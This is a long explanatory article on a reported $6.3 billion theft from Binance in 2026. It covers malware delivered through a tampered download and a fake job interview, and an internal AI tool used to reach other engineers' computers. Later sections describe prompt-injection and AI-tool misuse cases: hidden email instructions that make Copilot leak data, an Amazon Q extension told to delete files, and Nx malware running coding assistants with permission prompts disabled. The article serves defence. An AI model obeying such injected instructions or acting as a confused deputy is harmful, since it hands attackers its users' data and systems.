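# The $6.3 billion Binance theft of October 2026 and the internal AI tool used in it

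## The theft in outline and the terms needed to follow it

On 29 October 2026 attackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. In its incident report, published five days later, Binance (2026) traces the attack back to June. By its account the attackers got malware onto engineers' computers through a tampered download and a fake job interview, used one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet developers, and then sent the money out through the company's own signing system. The FBI holds North Korea responsible, which North Korea denies. Binance says that it, rather than its customers, will bear the loss.

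An exchange is a company through which people buy, sell and store cryptocurrency. Changpeng Zhao founded Binance in 2017 and stepped down as its chief executive in 2023, after pleading guilty to a felony linked to failing to prevent money laundering on the platform, according to the Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (Matthews, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people have money at Binance. It also describes a 2022 theft in which a hacker created 2 million BNB tokens out of nothing, worth around $570 million, and got away with around $115 million. The 2026 attackers instead took coins that Binance already held. How they did so is easier to understand after following an honest payment.

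### What happens when a customer withdraws

Suppose a customer has one ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in her Binance account and wants to move it to her own wallet. Until she asks, her balance is a line in Binance's database, much like a bank balance, and no particular coin is hers. Binance keeps the ether together with other customers' ether at addresses it controls. The blockchain is a public ledger that records how much each address holds, and thousands of computers keep identical copies of it.

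A wallet is the means of controlling such an address. It holds the private key, a secret number that authorises transfers from the address, but no coins. To pay the customer, Binance's system writes a short message (move one ether from this address to hers) and signs it by running the message and the key through a formula. Anybody can check the resulting signature against the address, but only someone able to use the key can produce it. The network's computers check that the signature is valid and that the address holds enough ether, then enter the transfer in the ledger. They do not check whether anyone at Binance meant to make the payment, so a signature obtained by a thief works as well as any other, and there is no bank that could reverse the transfer afterwards.

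Customers expect to withdraw their ether within minutes at any hour, so an exchange needs hot wallets, whose signing system is connected to the internet and can send payments without waiting for a person. A cold wallet keeps its key on offline equipment, so people must fetch a device and approve each payment by hand. Keeping everything cold would make customers wait for their money, so exchanges keep part of their funds in hot wallets and refill these from cold ones as they run down. The amount in the hot wallets roughly limits how much a thief can take at once, and at Binance it was high. Blockaid, a blockchain security company, reports in a write-up that appeared in Chinese as FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026) that a single transaction took about $2.5 billion from one hot wallet, known as Binance 14.

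A server that holds a whole key is an obvious target. Binance says that the hot wallet in question used multiparty computation (MPC), a method in which several machines sign together, each holding only a share of the key. In a simplified example, the key is 17 and three machines hold shares of 5, 4 and 8. Each machine computes its part of the signature from its own share, and a final step combines those parts without ever combining the shares. Real keys are about 77 digits long, and the arithmetic is much harder than addition. A thief who copies one share still cannot sign anything. But MPC protects only the key, not the decision to use it. If a properly formed request reaches the machines through the proper channel and no other check stops it, they will sign it no matter who wrote it.

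The steps would have been the same if the customer had asked for 100 USDT instead of one ether. USDT is a stablecoin, a token whose issuer (in this case Tether) undertakes to keep it worth one dollar. The issuer can also freeze the token at a given address, so that whoever controls the address can no longer move it. Nobody can do this to ether or bitcoin. The difference mattered a great deal on 29 October, because about 40% of the stolen sum was in stablecoins and the issuers froze most of that share, according to *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist* (Deutscher, 2026).

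Binance approves and signs transfers with an internal system it calls its wallet signing service. Large companies usually run such software in containers, packaged programs that their servers can start on demand, so that more copies can run when many customers withdraw at once. Starting a container requires permission, often in the form of a deployment token, a stored credential that lets anyone who has a copy start containers on the company's servers. Kobi Sivilya, the security chief of the software company Checkmarx, told Deutscher that this kind of access is held on the machines of developers and of DevOps staff, the engineers who run a company's servers. Binance first suggested, in its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, that a DevOps engineer's laptop may have given the attacker a way into a service container, and from there a way to submit withdrawals.

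An Ethereum feature that ordinary withdrawals don't use played a large part in the theft. Since May 2025, a standard called EIP-7702 has let the holder of an ordinary Ethereum account sign a delegation that gives a smart contract (a program stored on the blockchain) power over the account. The attackers got such a delegation signed for a Binance hot wallet, which let them keep moving money after Binance had suspended withdrawals.

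### The dates

The entries for June, September and 20 October follow Binance's report. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes that report. All times are in UTC.

- June 2026: an engineer on the wallet team downloads a tampered developer tool; Binance notices and replaces the computer.
- September: a second engineer, who is looking for a new job, downloads malware after a series of fake interviews.
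- 20 October: from the second engineer's computer, and with the help of an internal AI tool, the attackers take control of two wallet developers' systems.
- 29 October: between 20:05 and 23:56 the attackers move about $6.3 billion out of Binance's hot wallets.
- 31 October: the FBI states that North Korea was responsible.
- 1 November: Binance begins to reopen, in phases.
- 3 November: Binance publishes its initial incident report.

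The last transfer, at 23:56, fell on the morning of 30 October in Asia, so some accounts from there give the later date. Reopening was slow, and on 6 November Binance was still aiming to restore withdrawals of six tokens, including Litecoin, on 13 November, according to Smith (2026), *Binance Targets Nov. 13 Withdrawal Restart for Six Tokens*.

### How much the attackers took

Published totals range from $5.5 billion to $6.36 billion, partly because they count different blockchains and use prices from different moments.

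The low totals are early or partial. *Así fue el hackeo a Binance y estas son sus consecuencias* (Maldonado, 2026), published the morning after the theft, put the outflow at $5.6 billion; an earlier headline on the same Spanish site put it above $3.5 billion. Blockaid's figure of at least $5.5 billion covers six named blockchains: Ethereum, Arbitrum, Avalanche, Optimism, Bitcoin and Tron. The list omits Solana and the XRP Ledger, from which the attackers took about 970,500 SOL and 233.46 million XRP, by Binance's account. *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026), by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency for police forces and businesses, counts ten blockchains. The missing chains probably explain most of the gap between Blockaid's total and the rest.

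On 30 October Binance put the loss at around $6.3 billion, and on 3 November at approximately $6.34 billion. These look like the same estimate rounded differently, since Deutscher reported on 30 October that the company had set aside over $6.34 billion to cover the losses.

TRM also has two totals, which differ only because coin prices changed. The coins were worth $6.36 billion when they moved and $6.23 billion at the prices current when TRM reported, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026). That is a fall of 2%. If about 40% of the haul was in stablecoins, which hold their price, the rest lost between 3% and 4% in about a day. A total for this theft is therefore exact only if it comes with a pricing time. The FBI avoided the problem by writing "more than $6 billion". The "$8b" in the title of AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used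 fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), a Reuters story in a Singapore outlet, is in Singapore dollars.

All of these are gross figures. The $6.34 billion that Binance describes as "impacted" includes roughly $2.85 billion that it listed as frozen or intercepted by 3 November, so the thieves could still spend much less than they had moved.

The previous record was the February 2025 theft from Bybit, another exchange. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026), which dates from the spring, puts that loss at $1.46 billion; news reports mostly round it to $1.5 billion. By either figure, the Binance theft was more than four times as large. In December 2022, South Korea's spy agency estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen about $1.1 billion in cryptocurrency and other virtual assets over the preceding five years, the Associated Press notes. Binance lost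 more than five times that in under four hours. Bybit's money was taken from a cold wallet through a compromised signing interface. Keeping a key offline blocks some ways of getting at it, but someone still has to sign transactions and needs to see the right one when they do.

### Where the evidence comes from

The strongest evidence is the public blockchain. Anyone with an internet connection can look up the amount, time and receiving address of the XRP transfers, the 18,270 bitcoin that left a Binance hot wallet the same evening, and the Ethereum delegation. Outsiders could also watch the theft as it happened. Blockaid says its system raised an alert less than two minutes after the attacker swept Binance 14. Outsiders can therefore establish the size and timing of the theft without relying on Binance's account, although calculating the total requires knowing which addresses belonged to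 Binance and which outflows were ordinary business.

The ledger records that a valid signature existed but not how anyone obtained it, and accounts of the theft differ on this point. Blockaid's write-up, in FintecDaily's version, states as a fact that the attacker held a leaked copy of the wallet's private key. Binance said on 30 October that it had found no evidence of any key leak, and on 3 November that there was no single key under MPC and that the attacker had misused the signing service. A stolen key and a misused signing service would leave the same kind of signature on the chain, so nobody can settle this dispute from the public record. TRM's summary describes a compromise of the "hot wallet signing infrastructure", which fits Binance's version better but could fit either.

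Firms such as TRM and Blockaid combine the public ledger with their own labels for who owns which address, comparisons with older thefts, and sometimes private intelligence. Their totals are useful for checking Binance's, but their views on who did it are harder to verify. TRM names a North Korean group "with high confidence" and says it relies on sources both on and off the blockchain, but a reader can inspect only what is on it. These firms also sell tracing and security products, and publicity from a record theft helps them do so. This is some reason to be careful with their claims about how fast they spotted the attack, though not to doubt their arithmetic.

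Government statements are few and short. The FBI issued its alert on Saturday 31 October (The Korea Times, *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft*, 2026). The alert names North Korea outright, as quoted in Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the bureau worked with the US Secret Service and the tax authority's criminal investigators, and that it published a list of addresses that hold stolen funds. Anyone can inspect the addresses, but the public has to rely largely on the FBI's authority for the attribution itself. Binance also relies on the FBI, citing it on this point in its report and offering no finding of its own.

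Nearly every detail of what happened inside the company comes from Binance's own statements: the June download, the September interviews, the stolen credentials, the script that the attackers ran against the signing service, and the moment when staff received an alert. Dozens of news articles repeat these details, but they are retelling one report. Reuters added a few details from an unnamed person familiar with the incident, including that the tampered tool had reached the first engineer through a search advertisement.

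Binance has an obvious interest in describing its attackers as sophisticated and its own response as quick. It is more believable when it admits that the June infection exposed who worked on its wallets and that suspending withdrawals did not stop the outflow, because these admissions go against that interest. Its account has also changed. On 30 October it spoke of one engineer's laptop, and four days later of a campaign in several stages since June. Binance may be unable to fill some gaps, because by its account the malware deleted the attackers' tools and activity logs, as Deutscher reported. The company calls its report initial, is withholding some technical details so that other attackers cannot use them, and has promised a review by independent security firms.

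This dependence is greatest for the internal AI tool. Its use on 20 October left no trace on any blockchain, and Binance has not published the tool's name.

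## Keeping engineers' computers free of malware: the tampered download and the fake job interview

To misuse the AI tool, the attackers first needed access to a computer inside Binance. According to the company, they got malware onto two engineers' computers between June and September 2026, and Binance caught only one of the infections before the theft. Engineers are hard to protect because their work requires them to install unfamiliar programs and run code written by strangers, which a company can forbid its other staff to do. They often do this on the same computer that holds credentials for the company's servers.

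Binance refers to the people involved by letter. Engineer A, on the wallet DevOps team, installed the tampered download in June. Engineer B attended the fake interviews in September. Engineer C, a wallet developer, did neither, but the attackers reached C's computer through B's in October.

### June: a search for an AI coding tool

In June, Engineer A searched online for a popular AI coding tool and ended up downloading a tampered copy of Homebrew, according to Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews*. Homebrew is a program that Mac users install to get other programs, along with anything those programs need to run. Many makers of developer tools distribute them this way, which probably explains why a search for an AI tool led to Homebrew. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) also describes the download as a step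 towards installing the AI tool.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) and Reuters' unnamed source both trace the tampered download to a malicious search advertisement. AsiaOne reports that the fake appeared above the genuine version because search engines put paid results at the top of the page. An installer runs with the permissions of whoever starts it, and an engineer's permissions are usually broad.

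Binance's security team noticed something odd, replaced the computer and changed all the related credentials. The time between the download and the discovery limits how much the attackers could have copied. If it was an hour, the detection worked well, but if it was three weeks, the attackers had already copied most of what they were after.

A rule about where software comes from might have stopped the download. The loosest policy lets engineers install from anywhere and relies on endpoint protection, the security software on each computer that looks for and reports known malware and suspicious behaviour. This takes up none of the engineers' time, but each of them must tell a real download page from a copy every time.

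At a stricter company, staff check a version of each tool and store it in a catalogue on a company server, and engineers' computers can install tools only from there. Keeping the catalogue current is a lot of work for AI coding tools, because their makers release new versions so often. If it runs a month behind, engineers will look for ways around it. The strictest policy is an approved list, which lets a computer run only the programs listed. That suits a bank teller's terminal, but a developer creates new programs all day by compiling code, and none of them is on the list.

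Tyler Reguly, who works on security research at the software company Fortra, argues in Muncaster's article that companies need controls on what staff can download and run on a work laptop. He concedes that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without getting in the way of the work, and recommends finding a "balance point". That advice is sound but hard to act on, because staff lose working time to a stricter rule every day, while the company may never see its benefit.

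Some measures against the June trick are easy to take. A company can install Homebrew on every Mac before giving the computer to an engineer, who then has no reason to search for the download, and it can block advertisements in the browsers on work computers. Neither measure would have helped in September.

A company can tell that its rule on sources is failing when programs from outside the catalogue turn up on engineers' machines, or when the list of exceptions keeps growing. Both signs can appear long before any malware does. In Engineer A's case, either no such rule applied or it failed to stop him from following the advertisement.

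### What the June clean-up removed and what it could not

The June response followed the standard procedure, but the attackers still gained control of the same engineer's computer four months later.

| What the attackers gained in June | What Binance did about it | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| Control of Engineer A's computer | Replaced the computer | Nothing, as far as Binance has disclosed |
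| Credentials stored on it | Changed them all | Nothing, provided the list was complete |
| Knowledge of A's role | Could not take it back | All of it |
| Knowledge of his colleagues' roles | Could not take it back | All of it |

Later events suggest that replacing the computer and changing the credentials worked. If the attackers had still had a working password of Engineer A's or a hidden way into his new computer, they would have had little reason to spend September on interviews with Engineer B. According to Binance, they did not reach A again until 20 October, and then only through B's computer. This is decent evidence, but it assumes that the same people were behind both infections.

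Only a limited number of engineers at Binance have direct access to wallets, according to the person who spoke to Reuters. A thief who breaks into another employee's laptop has to search the company's many computers for the ones that lead to the wallets, and that search creates traffic that defenders can notice. A thief who already knows who works on the wallets can skip most of the search. That knowledge would stay useful even after Binance changed a stolen password, which it could do within minutes, because the company could hardly replace the wallet team.

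It is less clear how the attackers used this knowledge. Muncaster reports that they learned Engineer B worked at Binance from his profile on a recruitment site, so it may have played no part in their choice of him. It would have helped more in October, when they controlled B's computer and needed to decide whose to take over next. They took over the computers of A and C, who both worked on wallets.

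The clean-up also left Engineer A's permissions unchanged when he returned to the same job on a new computer. Replacing credentials locks out a thief who has the old ones, but it doesn't limit what someone who steals the new ones can do. By October his machine held a deployment token, which the attackers used in the theft.

How far a clean-up should go depends on what the defenders assume. If they assume the malware is the whole problem, they replace the machine and change the passwords. This takes a new laptop and perhaps a day's work, and it is enough for an ordinary infection. If they assume the attackers copied everything they could see from the machine and mean to come back, they warn the rest of the team, watch those engineers' computers closely for months and move the most powerful credentials off their laptops. This takes analysts' time and slows down the engineers an exchange calls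 at night when withdrawals stop working. Most of the time no further attack will follow, since much malware comes from criminals who want any passwords they can sell. After a few such false alarms, a security team will find it hard to keep up the effort.

For most companies the narrow assumption is probably sensible. But an exchange with about $2.5 billion in a single hot wallet has more to lose, and watching a handful of engineers more closely for a few months would have cost little by comparison. The clearest sign that the narrow assumption is wrong is a second attempt on the same person or team. Defenders will see it only if they are still looking and have told the people concerned what to report.

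How a reader should judge Binance here depends partly on when the company understood that the June infection had exposed the wallet team. If its staff knew in June, they had four months to act. If they worked it out only after the theft, the June investigation stopped too early, and that failure needs a different remedy.

The other question is what connects the June download with the fake job interview in September. An advertisement on a search page reaches anyone who searches, so it is an imprecise way to target one exchange's wallet engineers, and the download could have been ordinary crime. Binance presents it as the first stage of a single campaign, which its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, describes as "built over many months" in Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026). That may well be right, and investigators could show it fairly easily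 if, for instance, both pieces of malware received commands from the same server. Without such a link, the June clean-up may have been a complete success, and the theft would have begun with the job offer.

### September: the job offer

Engineer B was looking for a new job, and the attackers put him through what looked like a normal recruitment process. Binance described the process as follows.

1. Someone posing as a project director wrote to him on a genuine recruitment site. The director's company did not exist.
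2. He had a first interview with a supposed human resources representative, who shared a social media account with personal photos and videos on it. Binance says the purpose was to build trust.
3. He had a second interview, over a chat app, with a person who claimed to be the company's chief executive.
4. Near the end of that conversation the interviewer told him to download an "assignment", a coding test of the kind that many real employers set. He put it on his work computer.
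5. The test was a repository, meaning a folder of code with instructions for setting it up. The malicious part ran during the setup, so the infection did not depend on his getting as far as the test itself.
6. The malware replaced a component of a genuine developer tool with a malicious version, which connected to a server under the attackers' control and carried out commands.

The attackers also removed traces of the initial compromise, Greig reports.

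Press accounts differ on whether Engineer B spoke to the attackers by video. Constantin describes a video call with the supposed chief executive. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, writes that the follow-up interview took place over text. Muncaster quotes Binance as saying "in a popular social chat app", which could mean either. The difference matters because people often ask for a video call to check that a stranger is real. If there was a call, that check failed, and the attackers had either a willing actor or a convincing fake. Landymore speculates that AI may have produced the photos and videos on the social media account.

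Binance calls the malware "zero-day", which here seems to mean that it was new to security products. Security specialists mostly use the term for a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about, but nothing in the story requires such a flaw, because Engineer B started the code himself. Endpoint protection recognises malware partly by comparing files with samples from earlier attacks, and a newly written program matches none of them. Endpoint protection can also check for suspicious behaviour, but a developer's computer routinely fetches unfamiliar code, runs it and connects to outside servers, so malware that does the same stands out far less there than it would on an accountant's computer.

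The infection then went unnoticed for at least 20 days before the attackers moved on to other computers, and for at least 29 days before the theft. If Engineer B downloaded the test at the start of September, it went unnoticed for 58 days before the theft. Binance seems to have learned of the interviews only after the money was gone. It first suspected a DevOps engineer's laptop, probably Engineer A's, and did not mention a job offer that day. Claims Journal reports that a later post mentioned "additional points of breach". The investigators apparently started from the computer closest to the theft and worked backwards.

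### Where outside code may run

From a defender's point of view, Engineer B's mistake was running a stranger's code on a machine that could reach Binance's internal systems. Companies have several ways to keep such code away from those systems.

An engineer can open outside code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside the real one and that he deletes afterwards. Malware running there can't reach his files or passwords unless it escapes into the real computer, which is much harder than infecting the virtual machine. Working this way is somewhat slower and less convenient, and the engineer has to remember to do it. A separate laptop with no company accounts on it gives stronger protection for the price of the laptop. With either measure, repositories from unknown accounts on the work machines themselves are a warning sign that engineers are not following it.

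A company can also accept that ordinary laptops will sometimes catch malware, and have engineers with access to wallets do that part of their work on a second, restricted computer without email or web browsing. This would not have prevented the takeover of Engineer B's laptop, but it would have made the laptop less useful to the attackers. The drawback is that a second computer slows engineers down in an emergency. An engineer on call at three in the morning has to get to the right machine, and sooner or later somebody copies a credential to their everyday laptop to save time. The company can search everyday laptops for stored credentials to see how often this happens.

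The malware replaced a component of a tool, and a security team can also check for changes like this. Software publishers commonly provide a fingerprint for each file, a short number computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The team can compare the tools on its engineers' computers against these fingerprints. Frequent updates will cause false alarms, and malware with enough control of a computer can falsify the results of a check that runs on it. This check might still have shortened the weeks when nobody noticed anything.

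Most of these measures need the engineer's cooperation, which the fake job interview removed. An engineer who is secretly looking for a new job has good reason to avoid asking his employer's security team whether a recruiter is genuine, or opening the test in a company sandbox that keeps a record. Reguly says in Muncaster's article that employers should expect staff to interview on company time and plan their controls accordingly.

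He might have avoided the work computer for the same reason. Binance's wording doesn't make clear whether the interviewer asked for that machine or Engineer B just happened to be using it. An employer could promise that nobody will suffer for reporting a suspicious recruiter. This is easy to promise, but employees have to believe it, and if recruiters contact a company's staff all the time and nobody ever reports one, the staff probably don't believe it. Controls that work without the engineer's help are more dependable here, which is a reason to use the restricted second computer despite its cost.

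### The warnings and the count of 57

Binance knew about this kind of approach. In September 2025 its founder, Changpeng Zhao, warned publicly that North Korean hackers apply for jobs at cryptocurrency companies, preferring posts in development, security and finance, and also pose as employers and hold interviews, ForkLog reported. In July 2026, between the two infections, the company's chief security officer, Jimmy Su, warned about fake interview tests. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Reuters that experts and officials had been warning of such tactics for years.

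Binance nevertheless called the September approach "more advanced and deceptive than previously seen social engineering approaches", in a passage Landymore quotes. Most of what Binance has disclosed about it is familiar, namely an invented employer and a coding test containing malware. The social media account full of personal material may be the new element. Binance has an interest in appearing to have faced exceptional attackers, so its description warrants some skepticism until the outside reviewers have seen the messages.

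Engineers had been warned, but the warnings failed. Someone who wants a new job has to weigh a general warning about fake recruiters against a particular recruiter who seems friendly and has already interviewed him twice. Warnings take little effort and are worth giving, but they are weak protection to depend on when one engineer's error can give an attacker a way to the wallets.

Binance also says that it detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. According to Greig, these included fake job offers, malware disguised as developer tools, compromised browser extensions and malicious video conferencing tools. Barnhart takes the number as a sign that Binance is "just getting barraged". It is useful evidence of pressure, since it works out to roughly one attempt every five or six days up to early November.

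The published count of 57 stopped attempts is weak evidence of how well the defences work, because it leaves out any attempts Binance missed. If the September infection was the only miss, the company stopped 57 out of 58 attempts, or 98%. If it also missed ten others, it stopped 57 out of 68, or 84%.

Even with a complete list, the success rate would be uncertain. Suppose 58 attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If each has a 1% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁸, or about 44%. If each has a 5% chance, it is about 95%. One known success among 58 would therefore not be very surprising at either rate, although the second is five times the first. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from the ones that fail.

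It is also unclear what Binance counts as an attempt. Decrypt's *North Korean Hackers Try to Get Hired at Binance Every Day* is about Su's methods for spotting hackers who apply for jobs at the exchange. If such applications still arrived daily in 2026, Binance would have received about 300 by early November, so it cannot have counted each one among the 57. The June infection might be one of the 57 because Binance detected it and cleaned it up, but the company also describes it as the first stage of the theft.

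An outsider would learn more from how many attempts got as far as running code on a work computer, and how long each infection lasted before anybody noticed. A company can measure the true success rate by hiring testers to attack its own staff, because it then knows about every attempt, including those its defences missed. If the test uses a fake job offer, engineers who discover that their employer sent it to see whether they would take it may start looking for another job.

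### Did "vibe coding" cause the breach?

Two days after Binance published its report, Futurism said in the headline of Landymore's article that the hack happened "because its employees were vibe coding". Vibe coding means writing software by telling an AI model what one wants and accepting the code it produces with little or no checking. The term suggests a failure caused by a security hole in code that nobody has read.

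Nothing of that kind appears in Binance's account or in the body of Landymore's article. One employee, Engineer A, tried to install an AI coding tool. Landymore added the idea that he wanted it for vibe coding, but many engineers use such tools for other work, such as finding errors in code they wrote themselves. The malware was in the copy of Homebrew, so it arrived before he had generated any code with the new tool. Anyone who clicked on the same advertisement while looking for a photo editor would have had the same problem.

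The word "because" also overstates the role of the June download. In October, the attackers got into Binance's systems through Engineer B's computer, which was infected through a fake job interview. Tom's Hardware describes that malware as disguised as "a coding assistant", which would again involve AI coding, but this looks like a slip, since Binance wrote "assignment" and the other reports agree. If Engineer A had never searched for an AI tool, the attackers would still have controlled B's computer and could still have reached the internal AI tool from it. They might have taken longer to find the wallet engineers, and might have been detected while looking. On the public evidence, the June download contributed little more than that.

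Newly popular software makes good bait because many people are searching for it and few of them know what the genuine download looks like. AI coding tools fitted that description very well in 2026. An employer that wants its engineers to use these tools can remove much of this risk by supplying an approved copy on the day it asks them to start.

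## Limiting what an internal AI tool can reach

By 20 October the attackers controlled Engineer B's computer but apparently could not reach Binance's wallets from it. That day, according to Binance, they used one of the company's internal AI tools from B's computer to take control of two more computers. One belonged to Engineer A, the victim of the June download, and the other to Engineer C. They found a deployment token on A's computer and used it nine days later, from C's computer, to attack the signing service.

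Security specialists use the term "lateral movement" for going from one compromised computer to others in the same organisation. It is usually slow. An attacker with one laptop searches it for saved passwords, tries them on other machines, and waits for colleagues to log in somewhere useful. Binance gives a single date for the move from B's computer to the other two, so the tool may have spared the attackers much of this work, though they could have spent days preparing.

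### What Binance has not disclosed about the tool

Binance's report gives little about the tool beyond the date and the result. In a passage that Muncaster quotes, the company lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, next to fake interviews and malicious downloads. It has not disclosed:

- the tool's name, its maker or the language model it runs on;
- whether it only answered questions or was an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by running programs itself;
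- which computers and services it could reach, and with whose credentials;
- whether the attackers typed requests into it as Engineer B, planted text or code in it, or altered its software;
- whether A or C had to click on anything or approve anything;
- whether the attackers tried to reach anyone else's computer in the same way.

Later coverage has not filled these gaps. The Jerusalem Post interviewed Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, for *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, published on 13 November. Segal describes the tool only as "part of reaching two more engineers' computers".

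Binance may have good reason not to name the tool. If it bought the tool from a supplier, naming it could lead other attackers to look for the same product elsewhere. But the supplier's other customers would want to know that they are exposed too. Binance could solve this by telling the supplier privately and letting it warn them. If Binance built the tool itself, the tool's name matters far less than its permissions.

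### How the tool could have led to the other computers

A language model only produces text. To act on anything, it needs a program that reads the text, recognises commands in an agreed form, runs them and returns the results to the model. That program logs in to other systems with a credential, as a person would, so what an AI tool can do to a colleague's computer depends mostly on which credential the program uses. Three explanations fit Binance's account, though all are inferred.

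The tool may have acted with Engineer B's permissions, in which case malware on his computer could have opened it as he would and used it to do whatever he was allowed to do. An engineer cannot normally take over a colleague's laptop, so the attackers would have needed a further step to reach A and C. They might have had the tool search company documents and chats for a password that somebody had pasted there, or change shared code that A and C later ran. In a partly similar attack in August 2025, criminals published malicious versions of Nx, a program that developers use to build software. The malware looked for AI coding assistants already installed on the victim's computer and ran them with permission prompts switched off to search the disk for credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. The assistants had no special access, but using them meant the criminals did not have to write a good search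 program themselves.

Alternatively, the tool may have had wider permissions than the engineers using it. Companies often connect an internal tool to their systems through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. If that account could run commands on every engineer's computer, perhaps to install updates or diagnose faults, then anyone able to send the tool a request might have been able to run commands there too. Engineer B might then have reached A's computer through the tool without having permission to access it directly.

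The tool may also have carried instructions or code from one user to another. Many AI tools let staff share saved prompts, add-ons or notes that the model reads in later sessions. The attackers could have planted something harmful from B's account, and the tool would have run it on A's and C's computers when they next used it. Something similar happened in July 2025, when an intruder added text to the official extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the altered version before anyone noticed. The text contained a mistake, and Amazon reported no harm to customers.

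Binance's investigators could probably tell these apart from ordinary records, if those records survived.

| What the tool did | Whose account appears in the records on A's and C's computers | Could B have done it without the tool? | When the takeover happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted with B's permissions | B's, or one whose password the attackers found | Yes, more slowly | When the attackers chose |
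| Acted with its own permissions | The tool's service account | No | When the attackers chose |
| Carried instructions or code | A's and C's own | Only by getting it to them some other way | When A and C next used the tool |

The public clues are weak. Binance's word "compromised" suggests that the attackers changed the tool or got control of it, which fits planted code best, but companies also use the word for any system that an intruder has misused. Muncaster reports that Binance has since rebuilt both the tool and its access controls. Rebuilding the controls would be an odd priority if B's own permissions had been the whole problem, although a company that has just lost $6.3 billion may rebuild everything the attackers touched. Planted code would tend to reach whoever used the shared item, yet the only two computers Binance mentions belonged to people who worked on wallets. This suggests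 that the attackers could pick their targets, unless Binance left other victims out because they played no part in the theft. A service account with too much power seems the most likely of the three explanations, but a single published log entry could show otherwise.

### The confused deputy

In computer science, a confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with less authority misuses. Norm Hardy introduced the term in a short 1988 article, with a story about a company that sold time on a shared computer.

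The computer had a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something the machine can run. The company had given the compiler permission to write to a system folder so that it could store statistics about its own use there. The same folder held the company's billing records. Customers could not write to that folder, but anyone using the compiler could choose the file where it put debugging information, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that file, found that it did, and let it overwrite the bills.

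No component malfunctioned. The compiler used permissions from both the company and the customer, and it had no way to specify whose permission it was using for which file. Hardy proposed that the customer pass the compiler permission to write to a file along with the file's name. A customer who cannot write to the billing file has no permission to pass, so the request fails.

An AI tool with a powerful service account is in the compiler's position. Engineer B (or whoever is using his computer) names a target, the tool's account supplies the authority, and the target computer checks only the tool's permissions. If the tool had only B's permissions, it would not be a confused deputy, and the theft of his account would explain everything. If the tool carried planted instructions, it would be a confused deputy when it ran for A and C, because it would follow the attackers' text using A's and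 C's permissions.

The compiler had one weak point, the file name, and a programmer could fix it. A general-purpose agent accepts almost any request in ordinary language, so nobody can list the harmful ones in advance. An attacker can also put instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent reads, and the model may follow them as though they had come from its user. This is called prompt injection. In guidance published in December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advised designers to limit what a successful injection could do, because they could not count on preventing every one.

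In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed how this works in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An outsider sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions, and put confidential text into the address of an image on the attacker's server. When the employee's software fetched the image, it sent the text to the attacker. The employee never had to open the email or click on a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

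Copilot could leak only what that employee could read. When an agent can also run commands on other computers, the same kind of mistake gives an attacker control of those computers. Each system that a company connects to the agent adds to what an attacker gets by compromising one account. Companies connect many systems because doing so makes the agent more useful. An agent that can read the error log, find the faulty code and restart the server saves an engineer an hour, while one that can only read the log saves a few minutes.

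### Controls on what the tool can do

The most useful change is probably to give the tool its own account and attach the user's identity to every request. The receiving computer then gets a request from "the AI tool, on behalf of Engineer B" and allows only what both of them may do. If the tool may run commands on a thousand computers but B may use only one of them, a request from B works only on that one. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used advice on software security, recommends a version of this in its 2025 guidance on language models, which says to run each of the tool's functions in the context of the user who asked for it. But older systems accept only one account name and one password, and a team in a hurry will connect the tool to them with a single powerful account. Server logs that contain the tool's name but no person's are a sign that this has happened.

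Such a rule would have stopped the attackers if the tool had been using its own broad permissions. It does not stop a thief who acts as B within B's rights. To guard against that, the company has to reduce B's rights.

Least privilege means giving each user only the access that the job needs. The US standards agency NIST, in its catalogue of security controls, applies the principle to users and to programs acting on their behalf. When criminals tried to bribe staff at several exchanges in 2025, Binance and its competitor Kraken blocked them with AI and strict rules on employee access, while Coinbase lost customer data, according to DL News' *Binance and Kraken dodged Coinbase-style breaches using AI, employee access rules*. Access rules limit the damage because a bribed support agent can sell only the records he can open. A hijacked AI tool is also limited to what it can access, but that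 may include everything that hundreds of employees need for their jobs.

For an internal assistant, least privilege could mean letting it read code but not change it, or restart test servers but not log in to laptops. Read access still carries risk, because staff leave passwords in documents and chats. To cut excess permissions, a company can list those the tool has not used for three months and remove them. Someone will eventually complain that a task no longer works, and the company then has to decide whether the task justifies the access.

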